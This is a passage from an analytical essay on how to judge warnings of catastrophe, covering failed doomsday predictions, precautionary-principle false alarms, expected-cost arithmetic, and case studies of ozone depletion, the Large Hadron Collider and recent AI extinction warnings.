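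Overconfidence in one's own group causes a different problem. Like the members of Douglas and Wildavsky's sects, messianic believers divide the world into friends and enemies. Hughes adds that they see people who leave, or who teach a slightly different version, as more dangerous than open opponents. This loses them allies, and a few groups have turned to murder. They also tend to neglect ordinary politics, because they want approval for their mission more than votes for a policy. Such a movement will be slow to learn of its own mistakes, which is a good reason to check its figures against other sources.

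All four biases can make people complacent about a real danger as well as frightened of an imaginary one. A fatalist sees no point in preparing, and people who are sure that their own group has the answer may not look for a better one. Hughes's main example of optimism is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that humans would merge with superintelligent machines by 2045 and insisted that technological progress had continued through wars and depressions. Julian Simon, a critic of risk movements, was similarly optimistic when he claimed that the human population could go on growing for 7 billion years, so if millennial thinking is a reason to doubt Ehrlich, it is also a reason to doubt Simon.

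Hughes thinks apocalyptic feeling can also do good by pushing slow institutions to act, and he offers the Year 2000 computer repairs as a success. That is a poor example, since Italy did much less and had no serious breakdown. Disease is a better example. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government paid more attention to bioterrorism than to natural epidemics such as pandemic flu, which Hughes considered both likelier and deadlier. He wondered whether people had "not yet had sufficient apocalyptic anxiety about emerging plagues" for governments to prepare properly, and twelve years after he wrote this, American hospitals ran short of masks.

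## Whether past false alarms count against a new warning

On the fortieth anniversary of the first Earth Day, a writer in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2010) celebrated the fact that "doomsters have been wrong for 40 years" and would "likely be wrong again". The argument is that people have repeatedly predicted catastrophes that never came, so the next prediction will probably fail too. This is ordinary induction and needs no comparison with religion. Its strength depends on which past predictions we count and how closely the new one resembles them. Even if the conclusion is correct, it doesn't mean we should ignore the next warning, because some dangers are worth guarding against even when they probably won't happen.

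### Four quotations in an editorial

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. His posts about the danger of AI reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). Three days after he resigned, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) set his warning beside quotations from Greta Thunberg and Paul Ehrlich. The editors wrote that they would be concerned if they hadn't heard countless such predictions before.

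The Ehrlich quotation is basically accurate. Reason's *Earth Day Turns 50* traces it to the April 1970 issue of *Mademoiselle*, where he said the death rate would rise until "at least 100–200 million people per year" were starving to death. Famines killed a few million people in the whole of the 1970s.

Thunberg was repeating a website's mistaken account of a scientist's lecture. In 2018 James Anderson, an atmospheric chemist at Harvard, gave a lecture about the loss of floating ice in the Arctic. The website Grit Post misreported it as a warning of human extinction, and Thunberg tweeted the article's words. O'Rourke (2023), in *Social media posts distort 2018 Greta Thunberg tweet*, gives the full text, which begins "A top climate scientist is warning that". The editors cut that opening, so the claim appears to be Thunberg's own. Anderson called the extinction claim a "complete fabrication",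 according to *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023). It is fair to blame Thunberg for spreading the claim without checking it. But the tweet said that humanity would eventually die out if people kept burning fossil fuels for another five years, not that it would die out within five years. Anderson did forecast that the floating ice would be gone within about five years. That forecast failed, and the editors could have used it instead.

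Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives Coxon's warning in a heading as "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." Coxon wrote that people developing the technology "earnestly believe that it could", and the article quotes him correctly further down, but the heading turns his report of what his colleagues fear into a flat statement. In either version the deadline is still several years away, so the warning can't yet count as a failure.

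The editorial also quotes President Carter's 1977 remark that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. Carter said this could happen if consumption kept growing by 5 per cent a year, and he was asking Americans to help prevent that growth. Consumption then grew much more slowly.

So only one of the four quotations is a failed prediction by the person named. This is careless, but it doesn't defeat the argument, since the editors could easily have found better examples. In their 1967 book *Famine 1975!*, for instance, William and Paul Paddock predicted widespread famine in poor countries by 1975.

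### Better objections to the AI warnings

A stronger version of the argument compares current forecasts about AI with earlier ones. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that the field had badly disappointed the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1980s Japan spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a "Fifth Generation" of intelligent computers, which fell well short of its goals. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. But more recent forecasters have also underestimated progress. In August 2021 a group of forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by the following June, and it solved 50 per cent.

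The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else, and that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. Axios mentions other critics who think the companies are exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations. Both are reasons to give less weight to what insiders say, but they don't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger.

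The investor Marc Andreessen made the religious charge directly when he called people who fear AI an "apocalypse cult". Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* describes a more developed theory from the philosopher Émile Torres, that the people who fear AI and the people who want to build it faster share one "secular religion". Torres points to its promises of immortality and a paradise without suffering, which fit Norman Cohn's definition much better than anything in the campaign against nuclear weapons. Seth Lazar, another philosopher, finds the theory highly polemical and says it ignores much of the history of AI. Torres also expects the attempt to build this paradise to end in human extinction, so the theory, even if it is right, should not reassure anyone worried about AI.

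The best reply to all these critics is that people can examine the evidence. Coxon pointed to progress that everyone had already seen in hacking and other fields, and anyone with access to a model can test what it can do. But this evidence covers only part of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to NDTV, he thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about later systems that improve themselves. Tests of present models can show how quickly such systems are approaching, but not directly what they would do. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is too strong for the claims about progress but fair for the 10 per cent figure.

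### What is wrong with lists of failed predictions

A list of failed predictions does not show how often warnings are right, because that requires also counting the warnings that came true. It is just as easy to list only those. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, recall that in 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies in which officials had received early warnings and done nothing to prevent the harm. Someone who read only that volume might conclude that warnings usually come true.

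Many lists also mix religious dates with scientific estimates. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the fear of AI with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. But a preacher who calculates a date from the Bible and an engineer who estimates how often a pump breaks down use different methods, so the preacher's failures are not evidence about the pump. The religious failures also aren't independent of one another. The American broadcaster Harold Camping named dates in September 1994, May 2011 and October 2011, all from his own biblical arithmetic.

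The difficulty is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. A warning about a new virus belongs with predictions of doom, which have a terrible record, but also with warnings by epidemiologists, which have a mixed one. No rule determines which class is correct, so people can choose the one that gives the answer they want. People who issue warnings can do this too, by insisting that their danger is unprecedented and that no past failure is relevant. It is more honest to try several reasonable classes and see how much the answer changes.

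The last problem affects only predictions of human extinction. Nobody survives an extinction to record it, so any list of such predictions will contain only failures, however great the danger was. Such a record is therefore weaker evidence against a new warning than it looks.

Humans could not have observed their own extinction, which makes their survival weaker evidence that the danger was small, but people dispute how much weaker. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. The prisoner could not have noticed being dead, but he would still be right to suspect that they had meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's long survival may be some evidence that the danger has been small. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) calculated that, since our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, the chance of extinction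 from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They also checked for bias from the fact that only survivors can make such an estimate, and concluded that it was unlikely to have distorted the result much. But their estimate covers natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, not nuclear weapons or AI, which are less than a century old.

None of this helps Ehrlich. A famine that killed hundreds of millions of people would have left billions of others to record it.

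### How far a bad record should lower the odds

The argument from past failures still has some force after these corrections. Most warnings of worldwide catastrophe with a definite date have failed, so someone who knows nothing else about a new one should start by thinking it will probably fail too.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a simple formula for the chance that a prediction comes true after *n* earlier ones have all failed. If we know nothing else that separates the new prediction from the earlier ones, the chance is 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 2.4 per cent after 40 failures and about 0.5 per cent after 200. The formula assumes that the cases are alike and that nobody selected them for having failed. A typical list of failed predictions is selected that way, so it will make the chance look too low.

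These numbers are only a starting point. By Bayes' rule, a measurement 50 times as likely if the warning is sound as if it isn't would raise the chance from 2.4 to 55 per cent, or from 0.5 to 20 per cent. The record of failure still makes a large difference, because the same measurement leaves one warning more likely true than false and the other probably false. So it is reasonable to demand better evidence from people who predict catastrophe than from people who predict rain. Refusing to look at the evidence is unreasonable, and Issues & Insights came close to that when it explained why it wasn't concerned.

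### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most systematic attempt to check a list of false alarms concerns health and environmental rules. Critics of the precautionary principle, which says that governments may act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive, often complain that it leads to pointless regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples. They found 88 alleged overreactions, many from books by critics such as Aaron Wildavsky.

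They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show, with at least "high confidence", that the activity didn't pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and only then at individual studies. The table in Hansen and Tickner gives a verdict on every case, and the verdicts add up as follows:

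| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were also American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected a fungus to destroy much of the crop again, but the damage was much smaller than the year before. In 1977 the government required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it did so through a mechanism that doesn't seem to apply to people. Regulators refused for years to approve new uses of radiation to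 kill germs in food, though later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

The original lists of false alarms included damage to the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, all of which are real.

But four out of 88 is not the rate at which regulators make mistakes, because the 88 cases are only the precautions that critics complained about, not all those that governments have taken. The count also depends heavily on how a false positive is defined. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children, but it isn't counted here because no regulator restricted the vaccine. And if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false positives could rise from 4 to 36.

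Many of those cases may stay uncertain indefinitely, because it is very hard to prove that something is safe. A test that requires such proof will rarely identify a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the study's standard for calling a risk real was also too loose. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that Hansen and colleagues treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and took an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. If he is right, some of the 28 risks counted as real may belong among the uncertain cases, though this is very unlikely for acid rain or the ozone layer.

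Critics of precaution usually take the opposite view of the uncertain cases. A Hoover Institution article argues that there is no convincing evidence that industrial chemicals harm people by disrupting their hormones, and that activists and regulators demand restrictions anyway. Hansen and Tickner list the same chemicals as undecided. Both sides could accept that the evidence is weak and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about who should bear the burden of the uncertainty.

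Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced". Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that published lists of false alarms are unreliable and include many real dangers. Most of their cases also concern a single product or pollutant, so they provide little evidence of how often predictions of worldwide disaster come true.

### When it pays to act on a warning that is probably false

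In pure science, it makes sense to guard mainly against reporting an effect that isn't there. Shrader-Frechette argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that the priorities change when people's welfare is at stake, because missing a real danger can then be the worse mistake. How much worse depends on the harm each mistake would cause.

Suppose that a disaster would do harm *H*, that it has a probability *p*, and that a precaution costing *C* would prevent it completely. The precaution is worth its cost, on average, if

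*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

If the burden of a precaution is a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of that harm is above 1 per cent. Imagine 100 separate warnings, each with a 2 per cent chance of being true. Acting on all of them would impose a burden equal to one disaster and prevent two, on average. About 98 of the warnings would turn out to be false, but it would still have been right to act on every one, so a critic's list of those 98 would not contain a bad decision.

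About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms, but few people would want to abolish them, because sheltering for half an hour is a very small burden compared with being killed.

The swine flu programme of 1976 is a harder case. The US government set aside $135 million for the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner cite figures that put the cost of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics to the United States at about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. A fully effective vaccine would have been worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above 2 per cent, for one as costly as 1957's, or 3.5 per cent, for one as costly as 1968's. Experts had privately put the chance at 2 to 20 per cent, so the plan was reasonable on these figures, even though the pandemic never came.

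### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation assumed that the precaution would work perfectly. If it prevents only a fraction *e* of the harm, the probability has to be above *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*), so a precaution that prevents a quarter of the harm needs a probability four times as high. Lawsuits and other expenses raised the total cost of the swine flu programme to roughly $225 million. At that cost, if the vaccine had prevented only half the harm, the chance of a pandemic would have had to be about 6 to 12 per cent, which is well inside the experts' range instead of at the bottom of it. This estimate leaves out the people whom the vaccine paralysed or killed.

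Some precautions also cost money every year. If the yearly cost is 1 per cent of the harm the disaster would do, the precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent a year. A disaster with a 30 per cent chance of happening in the next fifty years has a chance of only about 0.7 per cent a year, so this precaution would cost more than it saved. Even a disaster that is certain to happen eventually may be too unlikely in any given year to justify the expense.

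According to a National Academies report on risk assessment, erring on the side of caution protects people only if it doesn't use up resources they need elsewhere or create serious new risks. Nitrites in bacon, for example, can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. American regulators limited the amount of nitrites instead of banning them, and required manufacturers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction.

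False alarms can also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. The simple calculation leaves out this harm. Campaigners who exaggerate also reduce people's trust in later warnings from others.

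The arithmetic fails when someone claims the harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, justifies any sacrifice, so the evidence no longer matters. Pascal's wager, which Ehrlich adapted, has this problem. The same reasoning can support opposite policies. Some people who want faster AI development say that failing to accelerate is the real threat to human existence, according to Religion News Service. If both harms are infinite, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either policy.

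Treating the harm as finite makes the question manageable again. A disaster that killed all 8 billion people alive today would be about as bad as anything can be, though some philosophers would add the loss of all future generations. At a probability of one in a million, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify some precautions but not unlimited ones. At one in a hundred, it is 80 million. Anyone who wants to base policy on the larger figure has to give evidence for the higher probability, and describing the disaster in more detail doesn't provide any.

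## Criteria for a well-founded warning of catastrophe

The six cases suggest seven things to look for before giving a warning a high probability. None of the seven proves that a disaster is coming, and a sound warning may lack one or two.

1. A causal mechanism whose steps other people can check. Nuclear winter depends on a chain from burning cities to soot, cold and failed harvests. Because researchers had spelled out the chain, the Kuwait oil fires could test part of it, and smoke that stayed low counted against Sagan's version.
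2. Dates or quantities that could turn out wrong. Ehrlich put his famines in the 1970s, so by 1980 anyone could see that he had been mistaken. Nobody can do the same with the Doomsday Clock.
3. Partial evidence before the disaster. A British shop's computer rejected tins of meat over a two-digit date in the late 1980s, which showed that the Year 2000 fault was real. Partial evidence can also shrink a warning, as the quiet start of New York State's 1999–2000 financial year should have done.
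4. Open revision after an error. The IPCC withdrew its 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers within months of the dispute, but Ehrlich moved his famines into the 1980s without explaining why.
5. Agreement from experts with no stake in the movement. Exxon's scientists worked for a company that would have preferred carbon dioxide to be harmless, and their projections of warming were accurate.
6. Remedies in proportion to the probability. Compulsory sterilisation does certain harm to prevent a famine that may not come. Borlaug's wheat was worth planting either way.
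7. A stated condition for standing down. In 1976, as Hansen and Tickner describe, British researchers gave the Fort Dix swine flu virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. A study on monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. American officials went ahead with mass vaccination, and apparently nobody had said beforehand what result would stop them.

Remedies and standing down are about what to do, so a warning can fail on both and still be true.

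### How the six cases score

The table scores the central technical claim in each case. The marks are judgements, and some are close calls.

| | Nuclear war | Famine and resources | Nuclear power | Year 2000 | Climate | Pandemics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | A major war could cause famine far from the fighting | Growth will exhaust resources and collapse | Core melts are likelier than officials say | Two-digit dates will make programs fail | Carbon dioxide will keep warming the planet | A severe pandemic will come and hospitals aren't ready |
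| Mechanism | Yes: scientists can test each step from fire to famine | Partly: the equations are explicit, but the rate of technical progress was a guess | Yes: one event can disable several safety systems | Yes: anyone can do the subtraction | Yes: it follows from basic physics | Yes: a new virus finds few people immune |
| Dates or quantities | Partly: temperatures, but no probability of war | Partly: curves with peaks, offered only as tendencies | Partly: opponents had official odds to dispute, but no agreed figure of their own | Yes: 1 January 2000 | Yes: degrees per decade | Partly: numbers for ventilators, but no date |
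| Partial evidence | Partly: smoke from smaller fires, with mixed results | No: the early curves look the same with or without a collapse | Yes: Three Mile Island | Yes: failures from the late 1980s | Yes: about 1.4 °C so far | Yes: the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 |
| Open revision | Yes: better models cut the cooling within three years | Yes: researchers published new dates with reasons | Untested: the claim has needed little revision | Yes: de Jager grew calmer as repairs went ahead | Partly: quick over the glaciers, slow over RCP8.5 | Partly: most plans stayed focused on flu after SARS |
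| Outside agreement | Partly: Los Alamos found much less soot | No: the Sussex group could postpone the collapse indefinitely | Partly: a review faulted the official study, but most experts thought American plants safe | Partly: programmers confirmed the fault but not the chaos | Yes: Exxon's scientists and a sceptic's temperature record | Yes: an independent committee called the world ill-prepared in 2011 |
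| Remedies | Yes: a freeze would have left 50,000 warheads | No: an end to growth everywhere | No: closing reactors before coal plants cost lives | Partly: right for banks, wasteful for fax machines | Partly: governments can adjust a carbon tax, but proposals vary widely | Yes: a stock of masks is cheap |
| Standing down | Partly: Sagan proposed arsenals too small to cause a nuclear winter | No: refitting the model can keep postponing the collapse | No: opponents named no acceptable accident rate | Yes: the calendar supplied one | Partly: warming roughly stops when net emissions reach zero | No: another pandemic is always possible |

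The loudest campaigners score much worse. This table gives the best and worst mark for one prominent claim in each case.

| Case | Claim | Best mark | Worst mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Lifton: a small number of bombs would probably kill everyone | Mechanism: he could point to the soot | Revision: he kept the conclusion when the models changed |
| Famine | Ehrlich: hundreds of millions will starve | Dates: he named the decade | Revision: he moved the date, then called dates unimportant |
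| Nuclear power | Yablokov: Chernobyl killed nearly a million | Quantities: he gave a figure | Outside agreement: few radiation scientists accept it |
| Year 2000 | North: every Western government will fall | Dates: he couldn't move this one | Partial evidence: the early failures stayed small |
| Climate | Hallam: 6 billion will die this century | Quantities: a number and a period | Partial evidence: deaths from weather disasters have fallen |
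| Pandemics | Nabarro: bird flu could kill 5 to 150 million | Mechanism: flu viruses do adapt to people | Quantities: almost any severe pandemic would fit the range |

A bold number is clearly not enough, since Ehrlich, Yablokov and Hallam all gave one.

Whether a movement deserves future trust is a separate question from whether the danger it warns of is real. Hallam's claim about 6 billion deaths is a good reason to distrust him, but it does not change the temperature record. A group can also behave well and be wrong. *The Limits to Growth* stated its assumptions, and later researchers have openly revised its dates, but the collapse may never come.

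### Clarke and Eddy's list

The best-known list of this kind is in *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked for the US National Security Council. Clarke was among the officials most worried about al Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. The book uses the name "Cassandra" for an expert whom people wrongly ignore. One of its examples is Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges in Louisiana and concluded before Hurricane Katrina that the New Orleans levees were far too weak.

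Clarke and Eddy drew up a "Cassandra coefficient" with four parts: the warning, the decision-makers, the person who gives the warning and the critics (The Washington Times, 2017). The parts contain 24 factors in total. Analysts are supposed to apply these with judgement and not as a formula, according to Garber (2017) in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*.

Many of the factors explain why officials ignore a warning, not whether it is true. For example, "initial occurrence syndrome" is the habit of dismissing a danger because it has never happened before. That may well be why officials neglected the levees, but a lack of precedent doesn't help distinguish real dangers from imaginary ones, since both can be unprecedented.

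Other factors describe the person giving the warning. Eddy told James Altucher in an interview about the book that Cassandras are proven technical experts who rely on data, doubt what most people believe, feel personally responsible for giving the warning and often have an off-putting personality. Ehrlich had several of these traits, but he researched butterflies, not crops, so the requirement for expertise might have ruled him out. Clarke told Big Think that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before. This would count against the climate scientist James Hansen, whom Clarke takes seriously on sea level partly because he was right about warming.

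Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applies the factors to the fraud of Bernard Madoff, one of the book's own cases, and finds that they would have given the warnings about him fairly low priority. When the reviewer applied them to several other warnings, the result was "a firm 'maybe'" each time. The reviewer, who picks investments for a living, also doubts the chapter on a man who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, because thousands of equally competent people warn about particular companies and most are wrong. A reader of The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* similarly argued that anyone who started a blog for every major city and predicted an economic slump in each would be right about a few.

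The most serious problem with the coefficient is that Clarke and Eddy mostly started from disasters and looked back for someone who had foreseen them, so they can't say how many mistaken experts had the same traits. The seven criteria have a milder version of this problem, because they come from only six cases whose outcomes were mostly known.

Two of the seven criteria are close enough to *Warnings* to count as borrowed. Partial evidence resembles Clarke and Eddy's demand for data. Claims that could fail resemble Clarke's description, in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, of Cassandras who hand their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong". The other five criteria come from the cases. One of these, outside agreement, partly conflicts with the book, since Clarke thinks a Cassandra often sees the problem before other experts do. The conflict is smaller if outsiders only have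 to confirm a step in the argument, such as the height of a levee, without agreeing that the city will flood.

Clarke also made a testable forecast. At MIT he said that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, and that the "consensus" was 3 metres by 2100. The IPCC's main projections for 2100 are around 1 metre or less. To reach even 6 metres by 2075, the sea would have had to rise by an average of about 10 centimetres a year from the time of the talk. It is now rising by 4 to 5 millimetres a year, so the forecast looks very unlikely to come true.

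### Ozone, 1974

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the signal for action on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to 1974. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they react with almost nothing. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to them:

1. Nothing near the ground destroys CFCs, so they last for 40 to 150 years and slowly mix upwards.
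2. At 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide then meets a single oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

This leaves the chlorine atom free to attack more ozone. A single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but there was partial evidence for the steps by which CFCs would destroy it. Other scientists had found roughly as much CFC in the air as factories had ever made, as expected if nothing was removing it. Chemists had also measured the rates of the main reactions. Molina and Rowland calculated that at constant production the gases would reach 10 to 30 times their existing level. They warned that recovery might take decades even if production fell.

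The warning also does well on outside agreement, because a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported it in 1976. An early remedy was modest, since manufacturers could replace most CFC spray cans with pumps or with cans that used other gases. Scientists revised their estimates openly, but the changes were confusing. Successive Academy reports put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The warning had no clear condition for being withdrawn, though decades of stable ozone measurements would have provided one.

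So the warning would have met the criteria, and it was correct. But applying them wouldn't have shown where the worst damage would be. Molina and Rowland had pointed out that scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere. Such reactions on icy clouds over Antarctica caused the ozone hole that British scientists reported in 1985, a year after the Academy published its lowest estimate.

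Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. Rowland (1996), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, noted that some of the gases had already peaked, but still expected large ozone losses every Antarctic spring until the middle of the 21st century. Anyone who insisted on seeing the damage before acting would have waited 11 years while the gases built up.

### The Large Hadron Collider, 2008

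CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started up the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. It sends protons around a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. A few critics feared that it would make a black hole that would swallow the earth. This would require several things to be true at once:

- Space has extra dimensions, which make gravity strong enough at tiny distances for the collider to produce a black hole.
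- The black hole doesn't evaporate. Most physicists expect it to vanish almost instantly through Hawking radiation, though nobody has observed this directly.
- It stays inside the earth and grows fast enough to matter.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues replied for CERN in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) with evidence from cosmic rays, which are particles from space that constantly hit the earth. More than 3 × 10²² of them have struck the earth with at least the energy of the collider's collisions. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the collider's two main detectors, so the equivalent of the whole experiment has already happened on earth about 100,000 times.

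The comparison is incomplete because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and, if it had no electric charge, could pass straight through the earth, while one made by the collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If there were only five or six dimensions, including time, such black holes would have visibly affected these stars. With seven or more, a black hole would need billions of years to harm the earth.

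The warning does badly on these criteria because its mechanism needed several departures from accepted physics, it had almost no outside support, and the partial evidence was against it. The collider has been making high-energy collisions since 2010, and its detectors have found no black holes.

The safety case doesn't fully meet the criteria either. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the reasons for confidence kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A 2003 CERN report then relied on Hawking radiation, but a year later a pioneer of the theory questioned it. The argument from dense stars followed in 2008. Ellis later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

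It should worry us when the reasons change and the conclusion doesn't, as it did with Lifton. But the argument from dense stars was better than the ones before it, because it relied on objects that astronomers can see. The lack of outsiders in the 2008 group is harder to excuse. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier article by Johnson, says all five members came from CERN's Theory Division, though the group's own report lists one at an institute in Moscow. Truly independent experts may have been almost impossible to find, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN.

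Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general problem. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if so, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. An earlier American collider had run for five years on a safety argument with a gap that two outsiders eventually found and repaired.

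Ord and colleagues assumed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15 per cent, and they thought that nobody had justified such a low figure. They were right to ask for a justification, but one seems available. Even if the argument from dense stars failed, a black hole would still have to form, fail to evaporate, stay in the earth and grow quickly. If each of these has an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all four is 0.01 per cent. Those odds are guesses, but most physicists would consider them very generous to the critics.

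A condition for withdrawing a warning may also apply to only one machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the safety analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider.

### Where the criteria would mislead

The Year 2000 problem scores highest in the table, yet it did far less damage than most of the other dangers could do. The criteria are better for establishing that a danger exists than for judging how large it is. A manager who used them in 1998 would have been right to believe the fault was real, but could still have spent far too much on fixing it.

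Judging warnings by their dates is also unfair to warnings about steady, low risks. Nobody can give a date for an accidental nuclear war, and if the risk were 1 per cent a year, decades would probably pass without one. A poor record on dates is therefore a weak reason to worry less about this kind of danger.

Waiting for better evidence is dangerous when the harm grows quickly. In early 2020, health agencies wanted better proof that the new coronavirus spread between people. If infections double every three days, a three-week delay multiplies them by 128.

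Some disasters give no partial evidence beforehand. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Ord and colleagues report that its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one kind of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Someone who suspected the lithium before the test could have offered a mechanism, but could not have pointed to an earlier bomb that had gone wrong in the same way.

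In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He was defending warnings about artificial intelligence, which critics in the Washington Post had said "sound closer to a religion than research". An AI that permanently escaped human control would be another disaster with no precedent on its scale.

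Price's rule is a good reason to investigate a warning that scores badly for lack of evidence, but it can't replace the investigation. The ozone case suggests what to look for, since Molina and Rowland had evidence for several steps in the process before anyone observed the result. If a danger is too new for even that kind of evidence, the warning may still be true, but we can't use the criteria to determine whether it is.

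### What to ask of critics

Critics of a warning also make claims about the world, so they should meet a similar standard. A fair critic names the faulty step in the argument, offers a rival forecast and says what would change their mind.

The collider dispute contains an excellent example of naming the step where an argument fails. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a black hole might give off dangerous radiation, at a power of about 10¹⁶ watts. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, put Plaga's figures into the standard formula and got about a tenth of a microwatt, smaller by a factor of 10²³. Plaga had used the relation between mass and radius for ordinary four-dimensional gravity where it didn't apply. Any physicist could check this, whatever they thought of Plaga or CERN.

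Other defenders of the collider made much worse arguments. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed said there was a minuscule chance that it "might make dragons that might eat us up", because quantum mechanics gives almost everything some tiny probability. The same joke would work equally well against the claim that smoking causes cancer. Johnson points out that no critic of the collider had argued from that kind of chance.

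Clarke thinks it counts in Hansen's favour that critics don't dispute his data. This test is too narrow, because a critic can accept every measurement of the Greenland ice and still doubt that it will melt as fast as Hansen expects. Identifying a faulty step in the reasoning is enough to challenge the warning.

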